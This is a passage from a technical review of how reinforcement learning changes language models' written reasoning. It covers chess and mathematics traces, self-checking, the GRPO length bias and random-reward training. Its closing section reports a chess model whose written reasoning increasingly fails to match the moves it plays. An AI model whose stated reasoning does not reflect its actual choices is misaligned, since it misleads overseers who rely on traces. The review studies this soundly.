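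Strategy changes of the kind that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied are rarer still, appearing in about 6.3% of all traces. If that rate held at both checkpoints, a sample of 20 traces would contain none 27% of the time. Ten pairs of early and late traces would include at least one pair with a change only in the late trace 46% of the time.

Measuring a rise in an existing behaviour takes more traces. A researcher needs around 80 independent traces per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% at the usual 5% significance threshold, and around 290 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%.

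Rollouts on the same position aren't independent evidence about positions in general. Some positions invite the behaviour and others don't. If the correlation between traces on the same position is $\rho$, then $m$ positions with $k$ rollouts each are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent traces. With 30 positions, eight rollouts and $\rho = 0.3$, the 240 traces are worth about 77. Using the same positions for both checkpoints recovers some of this, because the differences between positions partly cancel out. Still, for a claim about chess in general, it's usually better to add positions than rollouts. Many rollouts on one position are useful when the claim is about that position.

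### Labelling the traces

A written scheme has to define each label. "Considers the opponent's best reply" could mean that the trace includes any legal reply to the chosen move, or that it includes the one Stockfish would play. Attempted and correct checks should have separate labels, because the late ChessArena trace about the bishop, for instance, contains an attempted check but not a correct one.

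*A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) is a good example of how to build a scheme for labelling traces. Two experienced programmers read traces from five models, gave short names to what they saw, and then grouped and refined the names. They then independently labelled 425 further traces from the same sample. An arbitrator helped with traces that didn't fit, which led to one new category, for checks of coding style.

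The programmers' agreement on the 425 traces was 0.71 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction is large for rare behaviours. If two coders each mark 10% of traces as showing a behaviour, they would be expected to agree on 82% of all traces by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. At that level, the labels depend a good deal on who is reading, so a modest difference between checkpoints is weak evidence of change.

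For hundreds of thousands of traces, human coders aren't practical. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply a fixed rubric to traces in random order. On mathematics problems, its labels agreed with the majority vote of human coders at a kappa of 0.79. They also counted a trace as having no change of strategy if it failed an initial filter for cue phrases, or if the judge's answer was invalid or unsure. This avoids many false alarms, but it could miss changes that the model doesn't announce. If training altered the phrases a model uses, the count could change while the behaviour stayed the same. (Errors by LLM judges are a larger subject, which a later section covers.)

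Coders may still recognise a checkpoint when its name is hidden. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses the reasoning behaviours in a trace as clues to which model wrote it. Coders who have read a few dozen traces could probably do something similar, especially if the late ones are longer or have tidier headings. Researchers can test this by asking coders to guess the checkpoint for each trace. If the coders guess well, researchers should report that and perhaps automate as much of the labelling as possible. For example, a program can check whether a named move is legal without the formatting biasing the result.

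### Reporting the results

*$R^3$* (2026), a study on training robots to reason in words, gives counts for three checkpoints on the same 30 scenes: a base model, the base model after further training on examples, and the further-trained model after RL.

| | Base | After mid-training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in the clean format | 19 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average length in characters | 1,079 | 563 | 696 |

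The jump from 19 to 30 is far too large to be chance, and it came before RL, so anyone comparing only the base and final models would have attributed some of the effect of mid-training to RL. The study also describes the final model's reasoning as "reliable-and-deliberate". The counts support "reliable" better than "deliberate", which is a judgement about style.

Example traces are still worth printing, because counts don't show what a trace is like. Choosing the examples at random is enough to avoid cherry-picking. If researchers also include a striking trace, they can report how many others were like it.

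### Chess traces that a program can read

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided the problem of human coders by training chess models whose traces contain only moves. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and an 81-token vocabulary. They learned first from human games on Lichess, then from puzzles with example traces, and finally through GRPO on more puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

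To make an example trace, a pretrained model proposed eight first moves for a puzzle and played out several continuations of each, typically about five moves long. A program merged continuations that began the same way into a tree, then wrote out the tree one branch at a time. The answer after the trace was the continuation that an engine rated best. A trace in this format therefore records a search, and a program can turn it back into a tree.

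In one of the printed traces, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on f7 with the queen, which a knight on g5 protects. The trace lists about fifteen short lines, and three of them consist of just this move. Other lines contain mistakes. In one, the knight first retreats to h3 and the queen then takes on f7, again marked as checkmate, although the black king could now capture the queen. In another, a black knight moves on White's turn. The model still plays the right move. A program could find all of these errors, so a coder would not have to judge how convincing the trace sounds.

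### Averaging over 128 traces

To compare checkpoints, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 traces per puzzle from each one. After each trace, they read off the probability that the model gave to every legal move, and then took the average:

$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128}\pi(a\mid s,r_k)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a$ is a move and $r_k$ is the $k$-th trace. If half of the traces lead to a 90% chance of a move and the other half to a 10% chance, the model's overall probability for that move is 50%. Averaging the probabilities uses more information than counting the moves the model played, because it also includes moves the model nearly played.

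They first tested whether RL just makes the model more confident in what it already preferred. If so, each RL probability would be proportional to the SFT probability raised to a fixed power $\alpha$ above 1, as happens when the temperature is lowered. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting single $\alpha$ rose to 1.35 after 750 RL steps, but this fit accounted for only 17% of the difference between the SFT and RL probabilities. The best-fitting $\alpha$ also varied a lot between positions, with the middle half of the values between 1.14 and 2.81.

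A fixed power also can't change the order of the moves, and RL often did. Shen and colleagues sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move:

| Category | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move amplified | In the top three | In the top three, with a higher probability |
| Correct move found in the tail | Outside the top three, below 5% | In the top three |
| Plausible move promoted | Outside the top three, at least 5% | In the top three |
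| Correct move demoted | In the top three | Outside the top three |
| Wrong move amplified | Correct move outside the top three | Correct move still outside, and the original favourite, a wrong move, more likely |

On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves. On harder ones, it found more correct moves among those the model had been unlikely to make, but it also amplified more wrong moves.

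For example, on one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of its probability to a wrong move, `d6e5`, and almost none to the correct one, `b6e3`. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left `b6e3` unlikely. During RL, `b6e3` became the most likely move, but another wrong move, `b6b4`, kept a significant share of the probability. A single rollout from a late RL checkpoint could therefore end in either move.

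The categories are useful but imprecise. The hard puzzle counts as a correct move found in the tail, but that category doesn't reflect the probability left on `b6b4`. A correct move that goes from 4% to 10% may also count as found, even if the model still usually plays something else. A move at 4% wasn't really absent, since on a puzzle that needs only one move, the model would already find it at least once in 16 tries about 48% of the time. This matters for the dispute, discussed later, over whether RL creates new abilities.

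An amplification also has no minimum size. Even if RL had changed nothing, random variation between the two sets of 128 traces would put roughly half of the puzzles with a correct move in the top three into the "amplified" category. The real changes were presumably much larger than this random variation by step 750, but the shares at early steps are harder to interpret.

RL also made the models' moves less varied. The entropy of the averaged move probabilities, a measure of their spread, fell from 1.37 to 0.71, which is like going from about four equally likely moves to about two, assuming natural logarithms. A single late trace is therefore likely to be more typical of its checkpoint than a single early trace, at least in its move. Hard puzzles kept more of their spread, so they need more rollouts.

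### Wider search, but not deeper

Shen and colleagues then examined the trees in one run each for a 20-million- and a 50-million-parameter model. During RL, the trees grew somewhat wider, with more alternatives per position, while their maximum depth stayed roughly the same.

The proposed moves also improved. Each move's score was $(r-1)/(n-1)$, where $r$ is its Stockfish rank among the $n$ legal moves, so the best move scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The model's own moves improved more than the replies it predicted for the opponent. The correct move appeared in the traces more often, and the model became more likely to play the best of the moves it had considered.

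Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained a full solution line four turns long. RL seems to have taught these models to come up with better candidates and choose between them, much more than to look further ahead. This conclusion would have been hard to reach by reading a few traces, but it is based on only two runs of small models.

The traces also affected the answers. After SFT, models that wrote traces did worse on a single try than models trained to give the moves directly. This was partly because they planned for the wrong replies. When Shen and colleagues replaced the opponent moves in the traces with those from the puzzle's solution and let the model continue, its single-try score went up.

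### The effect of the starting checkpoint

Most of the paper concerns how pretraining affects RL. Shen and colleagues ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and fitted this formula for the share of puzzles solved on a single try:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the computation spent on RL, relative to a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the performance at the reference amount. The second determines how much each tenfold increase in RL computation adds.

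Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about two percentage points. The formula is only a local approximation, since scores can't rise forever, and it worked less well on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the relationship isn't limited to chess.

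Two checkpoints at RL step 500 may be at quite different stages if one had more pretraining, so a comparison between runs should report the pretraining as well as the RL steps. The choice of score also matters, because RL consistently raised pass@1, but for the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly.

### What move-only traces leave out

A trace made of moves can't contain a bad reason for a good move. The imaginary pin from the first section couldn't appear here, because the model can't write that a rook is pinned. It can only write moves that ignore what the rook could do. These traces can therefore show that a search includes the right line, but not whether the model can explain that line, or whether its explanations become more convincing without becoming more accurate. These traces also lack phrases such as "Wait, let's double-check" that could be counted. The closest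 equivalent is a return to an earlier line, which became more common during RL.

The tree format, like the headings in the ChessArena traces, comes from SFT. Shen and colleagues note that a different format might have changed in other ways. They also note that their models' reasoning is separate from world knowledge and fluency, and they don't offer their percentages as predictions for language models. If a model writes prose, a program could still extract and check the moves, but not the vaguer claims about the position.

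### Counting different solutions in prose

Matsutani and colleagues worked with ordinary written reasoning, mainly on competition mathematics. They compared base models with versions trained by RL, by SFT, and by SFT followed by RL. For each problem, they drew 256 responses per model, separated the correct from the incorrect, and grouped responses with similar wording. The number of groups served as a count of different solution paths. These are the averages per problem for AIME 2024:

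| Model size | Paths | Base | RL | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| | Incorrect | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| 7 billion | Correct | 7.3 | 3.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| | Incorrect | 82.5 | 27.2 | 38.8 | 14.6 |
| 14 billion | Correct | 7.5 | 1.9 | 38.5 | 31.0 |
| | Incorrect | 157.5 | 23.4 | 26.8 | 17.8 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT expands the set of correct paths and RL compresses the set of incorrect ones. They add that RL also reduces the number of correct paths. When RL started from a base model, that number fell in all nine combinations of three model sizes and three problem sets. When RL started from an SFT model, it rose slightly in three of the nine.

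A model that gets more answers right has more correct responses to sort into groups and fewer incorrect ones, which could account for part of the growth in correct paths after SFT and part of the drop in incorrect paths after RL. Higher accuracy can't explain why RL from a base model leaves fewer correct paths, since RL made correct answers more common, so I find that result the most convincing of the three.

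The groups also depend on wording and on the similarity threshold. The similarity measure compares short runs of characters, so the same argument in different words can count as two paths. Two incorrect responses from an RL model are almost identical, including a final step that loses a factor of √2. Two responses from an SFT model count as dissimilar, but both start by working out that two tangents have equal length and remarking that this might be useful later. For the 7-billion-parameter models, lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 reduced the SFT model's correct paths from 39.1 to 5.6, and the base model's from 7.3 to 3.3. The SFT model still had more correct paths than the base model, but 1.7 times as many instead of 5.4.

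### The shape of the reasoning

Matsutani and colleagues also split the responses into sentences and sorted sentences with similar meanings into 2,000 groups. They then drew a graph for each model and problem, in which each group is a node and a link joins two nodes when one sentence follows the other. When they ranked the nodes by how often responses visited them, the frequency $X$ fell roughly exponentially with the rank $R$:

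$$\log_{10}X(R)=\alpha-\beta R$$

RL made the decline in frequency from common to rare reasoning steps about 2.5 times as steep on average, while SFT reduced the steepness to about a third. On one AIME problem, frequency fell over ten places in the ranking by a factor of about 2.6 in the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, 7.3 after RL and 1.3 after SFT. RL therefore concentrated the reasoning in a small number of common steps, while SFT spread it over many.

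The base models' graphs had separate clusters with few links between them. After RL, a few hubs connected to most other nodes, while after SFT the graph was well connected without such a clear centre. Both kinds of training also increased the share of small loops, which Matsutani and colleagues interpret as backtracking and verification. But the RL and SFT models had similar shares of loops despite very different accuracy, so the share of loops alone is a poor measure of reasoning quality.

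The base and SFT models differed in more than their training, which makes them harder to compare. The SFT models used a different prompt template and wrote much longer responses, and the extra length gave them more chances to visit rare nodes. At the two smaller sizes, the base and RL models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the SFT models. The 14-billion-parameter models all had the same limit and still showed the main pattern, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons of a model before and after RL are better controlled, because both versions in each pair used the same template and limit.

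These were public models from several developers, not checkpoints from one training run, and Matsutani and colleagues didn't control for differences in the training data. As a partial check, they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on a dataset with a single response per problem. SFT again increased the number of correct paths on AIME 2024, from 4.4 to 6.9, but by far less than in the public model. Most of the new paths were incorrect, with the number of incorrect paths rising from 88.2 to 188.9.

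Matsutani and colleagues' finding that RL narrows reasoning is compatible with the wider search trees in the chess models. They measured variety across separate responses, while the width of a tree measures how many options the model considers within one trace. A model can list more moves in every trace and still write much the same trace each time.

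## Do longer traces and more self-checking mean better reasoning?

The best-known trace from RL comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, with no SFT in between. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers printed part of an answer by an intermediate checkpoint. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

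where $a>1$. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$, which is correct. After a gap in the printed text, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over.

The model's new attempt repeats the old one, as far as the researchers print it. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and is about to square again when the excerpt stops. Neither attempt in the excerpt reaches what should be the next step, which is to factor the equation into $(x^2-x-a)(x^2+x+1-a)=0$ and discard the roots that don't satisfy the original equation. The researchers present this as a model learning to rethink, but the example shows that the model wrote about re-evaluating its work, not that doing so helped.

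DeepSeek also had broader evidence. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. The revised version of the paper, published in *Nature*, links the "aha moment" to a sudden increase in the word "wait" in the model's reflections and treats this as a clear sign of the model's "self-evolution".

The revised text also describes the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation", which isn't quite right, judging by the training details. DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both length and performance jumped as a result.

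Counts of self-checking at two checkpoints can show that the behaviour became more common, but not whether it accompanies or causes correct answers. To find out whether it accompanies them, researchers have to compare responses with and without self-checking, preferably on the same problems. To show that it causes them, researchers have to add or remove self-checking and see how the scores change.

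### Self-checking before RL

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models already write such passages before RL. They gave several base models (models that have had only pretraining) 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. One of these models was DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found self-reflection hard to detect. A search for phrases such as "check again" wrongly flagged a response that only described how to try one number after another. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrongly flagged another that only moved on to the next candidate. The researchers therefore combined the two methods.

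Nearly all the base models wrote self-reflective passages, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. Answering a trigonometry question, it wrote "Aha!" just before what looks like a misuse of an identity. This behaviour was therefore present before RL, although R1-Zero showed it more often than DeepSeek-V3-Base.

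To see whether self-reflection accompanied correct answers, they took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. This is a good comparison because it holds the question fixed, and it suggests that self-reflection isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer. It doesn't show that self-reflection is useless, since the reflective responses were more accurate on the remaining questions.

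The lengths of the responses are also revealing. These are averages in characters:

| | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect responses | 1,039 | 8,206 |

R1-Zero is far more accurate than the base model, and its responses, both right and wrong, are about eight times as long. Yet within each model, wrong responses are about 1.7 times as long as right ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because harder questions need longer responses and also produce more errors. A long trace from a late checkpoint isn't more likely to be right than a short one from the same checkpoint, and may well be less likely.

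### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Some of the growth in length may come from the training formula itself. GRPO's original form averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the responses. Leaving out a limit on the size of updates, which comes up again below, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\cdots+\rho_{i,n_i}\right)$$

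where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the new probability of token $t$ with its probability before the update. At the start of an update, every ratio is 1, so each token receives a push proportional to $A_i/n_i$.

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other is 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, while each token in the long answer gets only −0.001.

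This favours long wrong answers over short ones. If the two wrong answers are identical up to the point where the short one ends, training pushes the model away from ending there ten times as hard as it pushes it away from continuing, although both choices led to a wrong answer. The model therefore learns to continue. Among correct answers, training favours short ones, because they get a larger push per token.

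Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's own length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here is a group with two correct and two wrong answers, using a constant of 1,000:

| Answer | Tokens | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, Dr. GRPO |
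|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

(The smaller numbers under Dr. GRPO don't matter in themselves, because a developer can increase the learning rate.)

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a separate bias, based on question difficulty. The division triples the size of the push when one of eight rollouts is correct, but only doubles it when four are. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore receive extra weight.

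Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and, separately, Dr. GRPO. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. They kept growing after the reward began rising more slowly with GRPO, but not with Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems without losing accuracy. So some of the extra length under GRPO was unrelated to better reasoning.

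The bias can't easily explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. By itself, it should make correct answers shorter, but R1-Zero's correct answers became eight times as long. By lengthening wrong answers, the bias could also have lengthened correct ones, since a model can't predict which of its answers will be wrong. However, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* compares the probabilities of whole responses and doesn't divide by length, so R1-Zero's training may not have had this bias, depending on how DeepSeek implemented the formula.

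The same caution applies to ChessArena, where response length rose along with reward. Its training used verl, one of five open-source codebases in which Liu, Chen and colleagues found the length bias. But ChessArena also adopted methods from Dr. GRPO and two other variants, without specifying which parts. If it removed the division by length, this bias can't explain the rise in length. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL on a range of open models, uses another correction. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally.

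### Teaching a model to backtrack before RL

The strongest evidence that self-checking matters comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which examines why RL improves some models much more than others. Its main test is Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$.

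Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models of about the same size, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of training with PPO, an older RL method from which GRPO derives, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini then counted four behaviours in the traces: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Even before RL, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. During RL, Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their pretraining data, so this comparison alone can't show that the behaviours caused Qwen's improvement.

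Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the starting behaviour directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems using only specified behaviours, then fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 examples of each kind before RL. They call this priming. Llama's results depended on what the examples contained:

| Examples used for priming | Llama's result after RL |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
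| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large improvement, similar to Qwen's |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Meaningless filler as long as the examples with all four behaviours | About 30–35% |

The filler condition shows that room for a longer response isn't enough. The condition with wrong solutions makes it unlikely that Llama was simply learning correct answers from Claude. Priming with empty reasoning hurt Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had shown before.

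When the model was primed with all four behaviours, RL increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and working backward. When the priming examples combined backtracking with only subgoal setting or only working backward, that second behaviour persisted through training. So RL does not reinforce every behaviour that sounds thoughtful, and which ones it keeps depends partly on what else the model does.

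The Countdown examples might have taught Llama something about the game itself, so Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours and others that mostly lacked them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens per set. After extra pretraining on the set with the behaviours, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during RL, but it improved little after extra pretraining on the other set.

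These experiments support the causal claim that a model can gain more from RL if it already backtracks and verifies. This is plausible because RL can only reinforce what appears in successful rollouts. It doesn't follow that each "let me check" makes the answer that contains it more likely to be correct.

The examples with the behaviours also differ from the filler in that they contain real arithmetic and a search through possible combinations, even when the final answer is wrong. All five sets of behaviour examples include backtracking, so the experiments provide less evidence about what the other three behaviours contribute on their own. Countdown is also unusually well suited to trying one approach, abandoning it and trying another. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task, and mention games and programming as open questions.

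Qwen's traces also changed in a way that would mislead anyone who counted phrases. Early in RL, it wrote explicit checks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it often tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. The written checks became less common, although the model was still, in effect, checking its results.

### Do changes of approach help?

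d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, whose sampling methods came up in the previous section, also tested whether changes of strategy within a trace go with correct answers. Besides the mathematics problems, they gave the smallest model cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way on a crowded grid. The prompts invited the models to reconsider their work.

Changes of approach didn't become more common with training. For the smallest model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.6% of traces with a change of approach were correct, compared with 16.4% of the others. That gap is misleading, though. More than four-fifths of the changes were in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without them. The results for each task are more informative:

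| Model and task | Traces with a change | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In mathematics, traces that change approach are clearly more often wrong, partly because models change approach more often on harder problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problems and adjusted for temperature, the smallest model's accuracy deficit shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. The same adjustment reduced the apparent benefit of changing approach in crosswords from 10.5 points to 3.3, which could easily be chance.

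The remaining deficit doesn't establish their conclusion that changes of approach are "generally harmful to accuracy". A model may change approach because its current attempt is going badly, and the change could improve its chances even if such changes appear mostly in failed traces. Someone who only observes the traces can't tell these explanations apart.

The effect didn't become positive later in training either. At a temperature of 0.7, traces with a change were about 6 points less accurate in mathematics and 3 points less accurate in crosswords, after adjusting for the problem and the training step. But these models learned fairly little during RL. The smallest model went from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% in crosswords. R1-Zero was trained far more extensively, so a pattern absent from these small runs might still have developed there.

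d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did test DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Zero's successor) and GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, but the results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to use. The text reports changes in at most 0.25% of its traces, while a table gives 4.96%.

They also defined a stricter "aha moment", which has to meet three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model almost always failed the problem.
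2. At those checkpoints, it rarely changed approach on the problem.
3. At the current checkpoint, traces with a change are more often correct than traces overall.

This is much stricter than searching for the word "wait", because the behaviour must be both new and associated with success. Fewer than 2% of samples met the conditions. Even these cases don't prove that the change of approach caused the success, since the third condition only compares traces the model happened to write.

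### Telling a model to reconsider

To test for a causal effect, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model answer each problem, then queried it again with an added instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics, but by only 0.45 points in crosswords and barely at all in Rush Hour.

The second pass in mathematics corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. These are nearly equal shares, about 23% of the wrong answers and about 23% of the right ones. The score rose because there were twice as many wrong answers to begin with. If the same rates held for a model that started at 60%, reconsidering would lower its score to about 56%. The rates would surely differ for a stronger model, but the calculation shows that a gain from reconsidering doesn't require the model to detect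 its own errors.

The gains were larger on responses where the model was less certain of its next tokens, so it may be best to ask for a second attempt only in those cases. But the instruction asks the model both to reconsider and to think step by step, and thinking step by step is a well-known way to get better answers. Adding only the step-by-step part to some of the prompts would help separate the two effects.

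This experiment changes the prompt, so it shows that a particular instruction can help this model in mathematics, but not that the model's own changes of approach help. Among the model's least certain mathematics traces, those with a change of approach were still 7 points less accurate than those without one.

### Style can change under random rewards

Even when a behaviour becomes more common as scores rise, the reward may not have taught the model that the behaviour works. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the format and 24.1 from rewarding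 incorrect answers.

The traces changed as well. Before RL, about 65% of the model's responses contained what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes out Python-like code without running it. After RL with uninformative rewards, more than 90% did. Random rewards gave the model no feedback on its answers, but someone comparing early and late traces could easily have concluded from the more consistent, more programmatic style and the much higher score that the model had used such feedback to discover a better method.

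Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, added in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that code reasoning rose and fell with accuracy during training. The behaviour became more common, and it may have contributed to the model's success if code is a more reliable way for this model to solve problems. But the random reward couldn't have reinforced it for being useful.

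Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, a limit on how far an update can change a token's probability, makes random rewards favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, the random pushes up and down should cancel out on average. With a typical limit of 20%, training stops raising the probability of a token that started at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that started at 90% would reach its limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its probability from rising.

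That explanation is still disputed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, a later study argues that the clipping bias is too small to have this effect and reports gains from random rewards in non-Qwen models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipping under random rewards mainly affects how varied the model's responses are.

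Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised answers. If so, the code in the traces might have little to do with how the model got many of its answers.

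The prompt may be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the same model, with no additional training, scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual prompt template and 69.0% with no template. This 18-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards, so some of the apparent learning during RL could be the model recovering from a poorly suited prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize the random-reward paper and other RL papers for measuring improvement from baselines that are too low. RL should at least outperform the original model with a better prompt.

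Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later found that their effect on OLMo 2 depended on both the starting checkpoint and the prompt. In one experiment, which used random tokens as questions, training with a mathematics instruction attached had very different results from training on the tokens alone. The instruction seems to bring out useful behaviour that random updates can then reinforce.

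*Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards as a control. This control would be useful for studying traces as well as scores. For ChessArena, researchers could take the SFT checkpoint, train one copy with the real chess reward and another with random rewards, and count phrases such as "let's double-check" in both. If the phrases became equally common in the two copies, researchers could not infer from the increase whether checking leads to better moves.

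## Does the written reasoning still lead to the chosen move after reinforcement learning?

The written reasoning does not always lead to the chosen move after RL. Dionisopoulos and colleagues applied RL to chess models that differed mainly in their SFT data. The models with the most training all learned to play much better, but one of them increasingly chose moves that had little to do with its written reasoning. The others' reasoning mostly still led to their moves.

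### Best moves and best lines

All the models started from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct. The Best Move model learned from the bare best moves described in the first section, and the Best Line model from the lines of several moves. Both also learned from other material, including chess analyses by Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from Meta, so both could write a trace before RL. A third model learned from the Best Move data and then the Best Line data, so it had twice as much SFT as the others.

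RL then used about 16,000 questions of four kinds. The model had to play a move without seeing a list of legal ones, choose the best of five moves, choose the worst of five, or list the legal moves of one piece. The reward didn't depend on whether the trace was true or matched the answer. In this table, each cell gives the result after SFT and then after RL:

| | Best Move | Best Line | Best Move, then Best Line |
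|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a legal move | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% | 54% → 98% |
| Average rank of its legal moves (1 is best) | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Picks the best of five | 29% → 60% | 28% → 57% | 31% → 62% |
| Picks the worst of five | 33% → 58% | 33% → 62% | 31% → 64% |
| Share of moves in the trace that are legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% | 47% → 90% |
| Judged reasoning quality (1–10) | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

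For the last row, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, graded 400 traces per model on efficacy, efficiency and faithfulness, and the table gives the average of the three grades. As in the first section, faithfulness means only that the reasoning agrees with the final answer. The Best Move model averaged 2.2, and no grade can be below 1, so its faithfulness grade was below 5.

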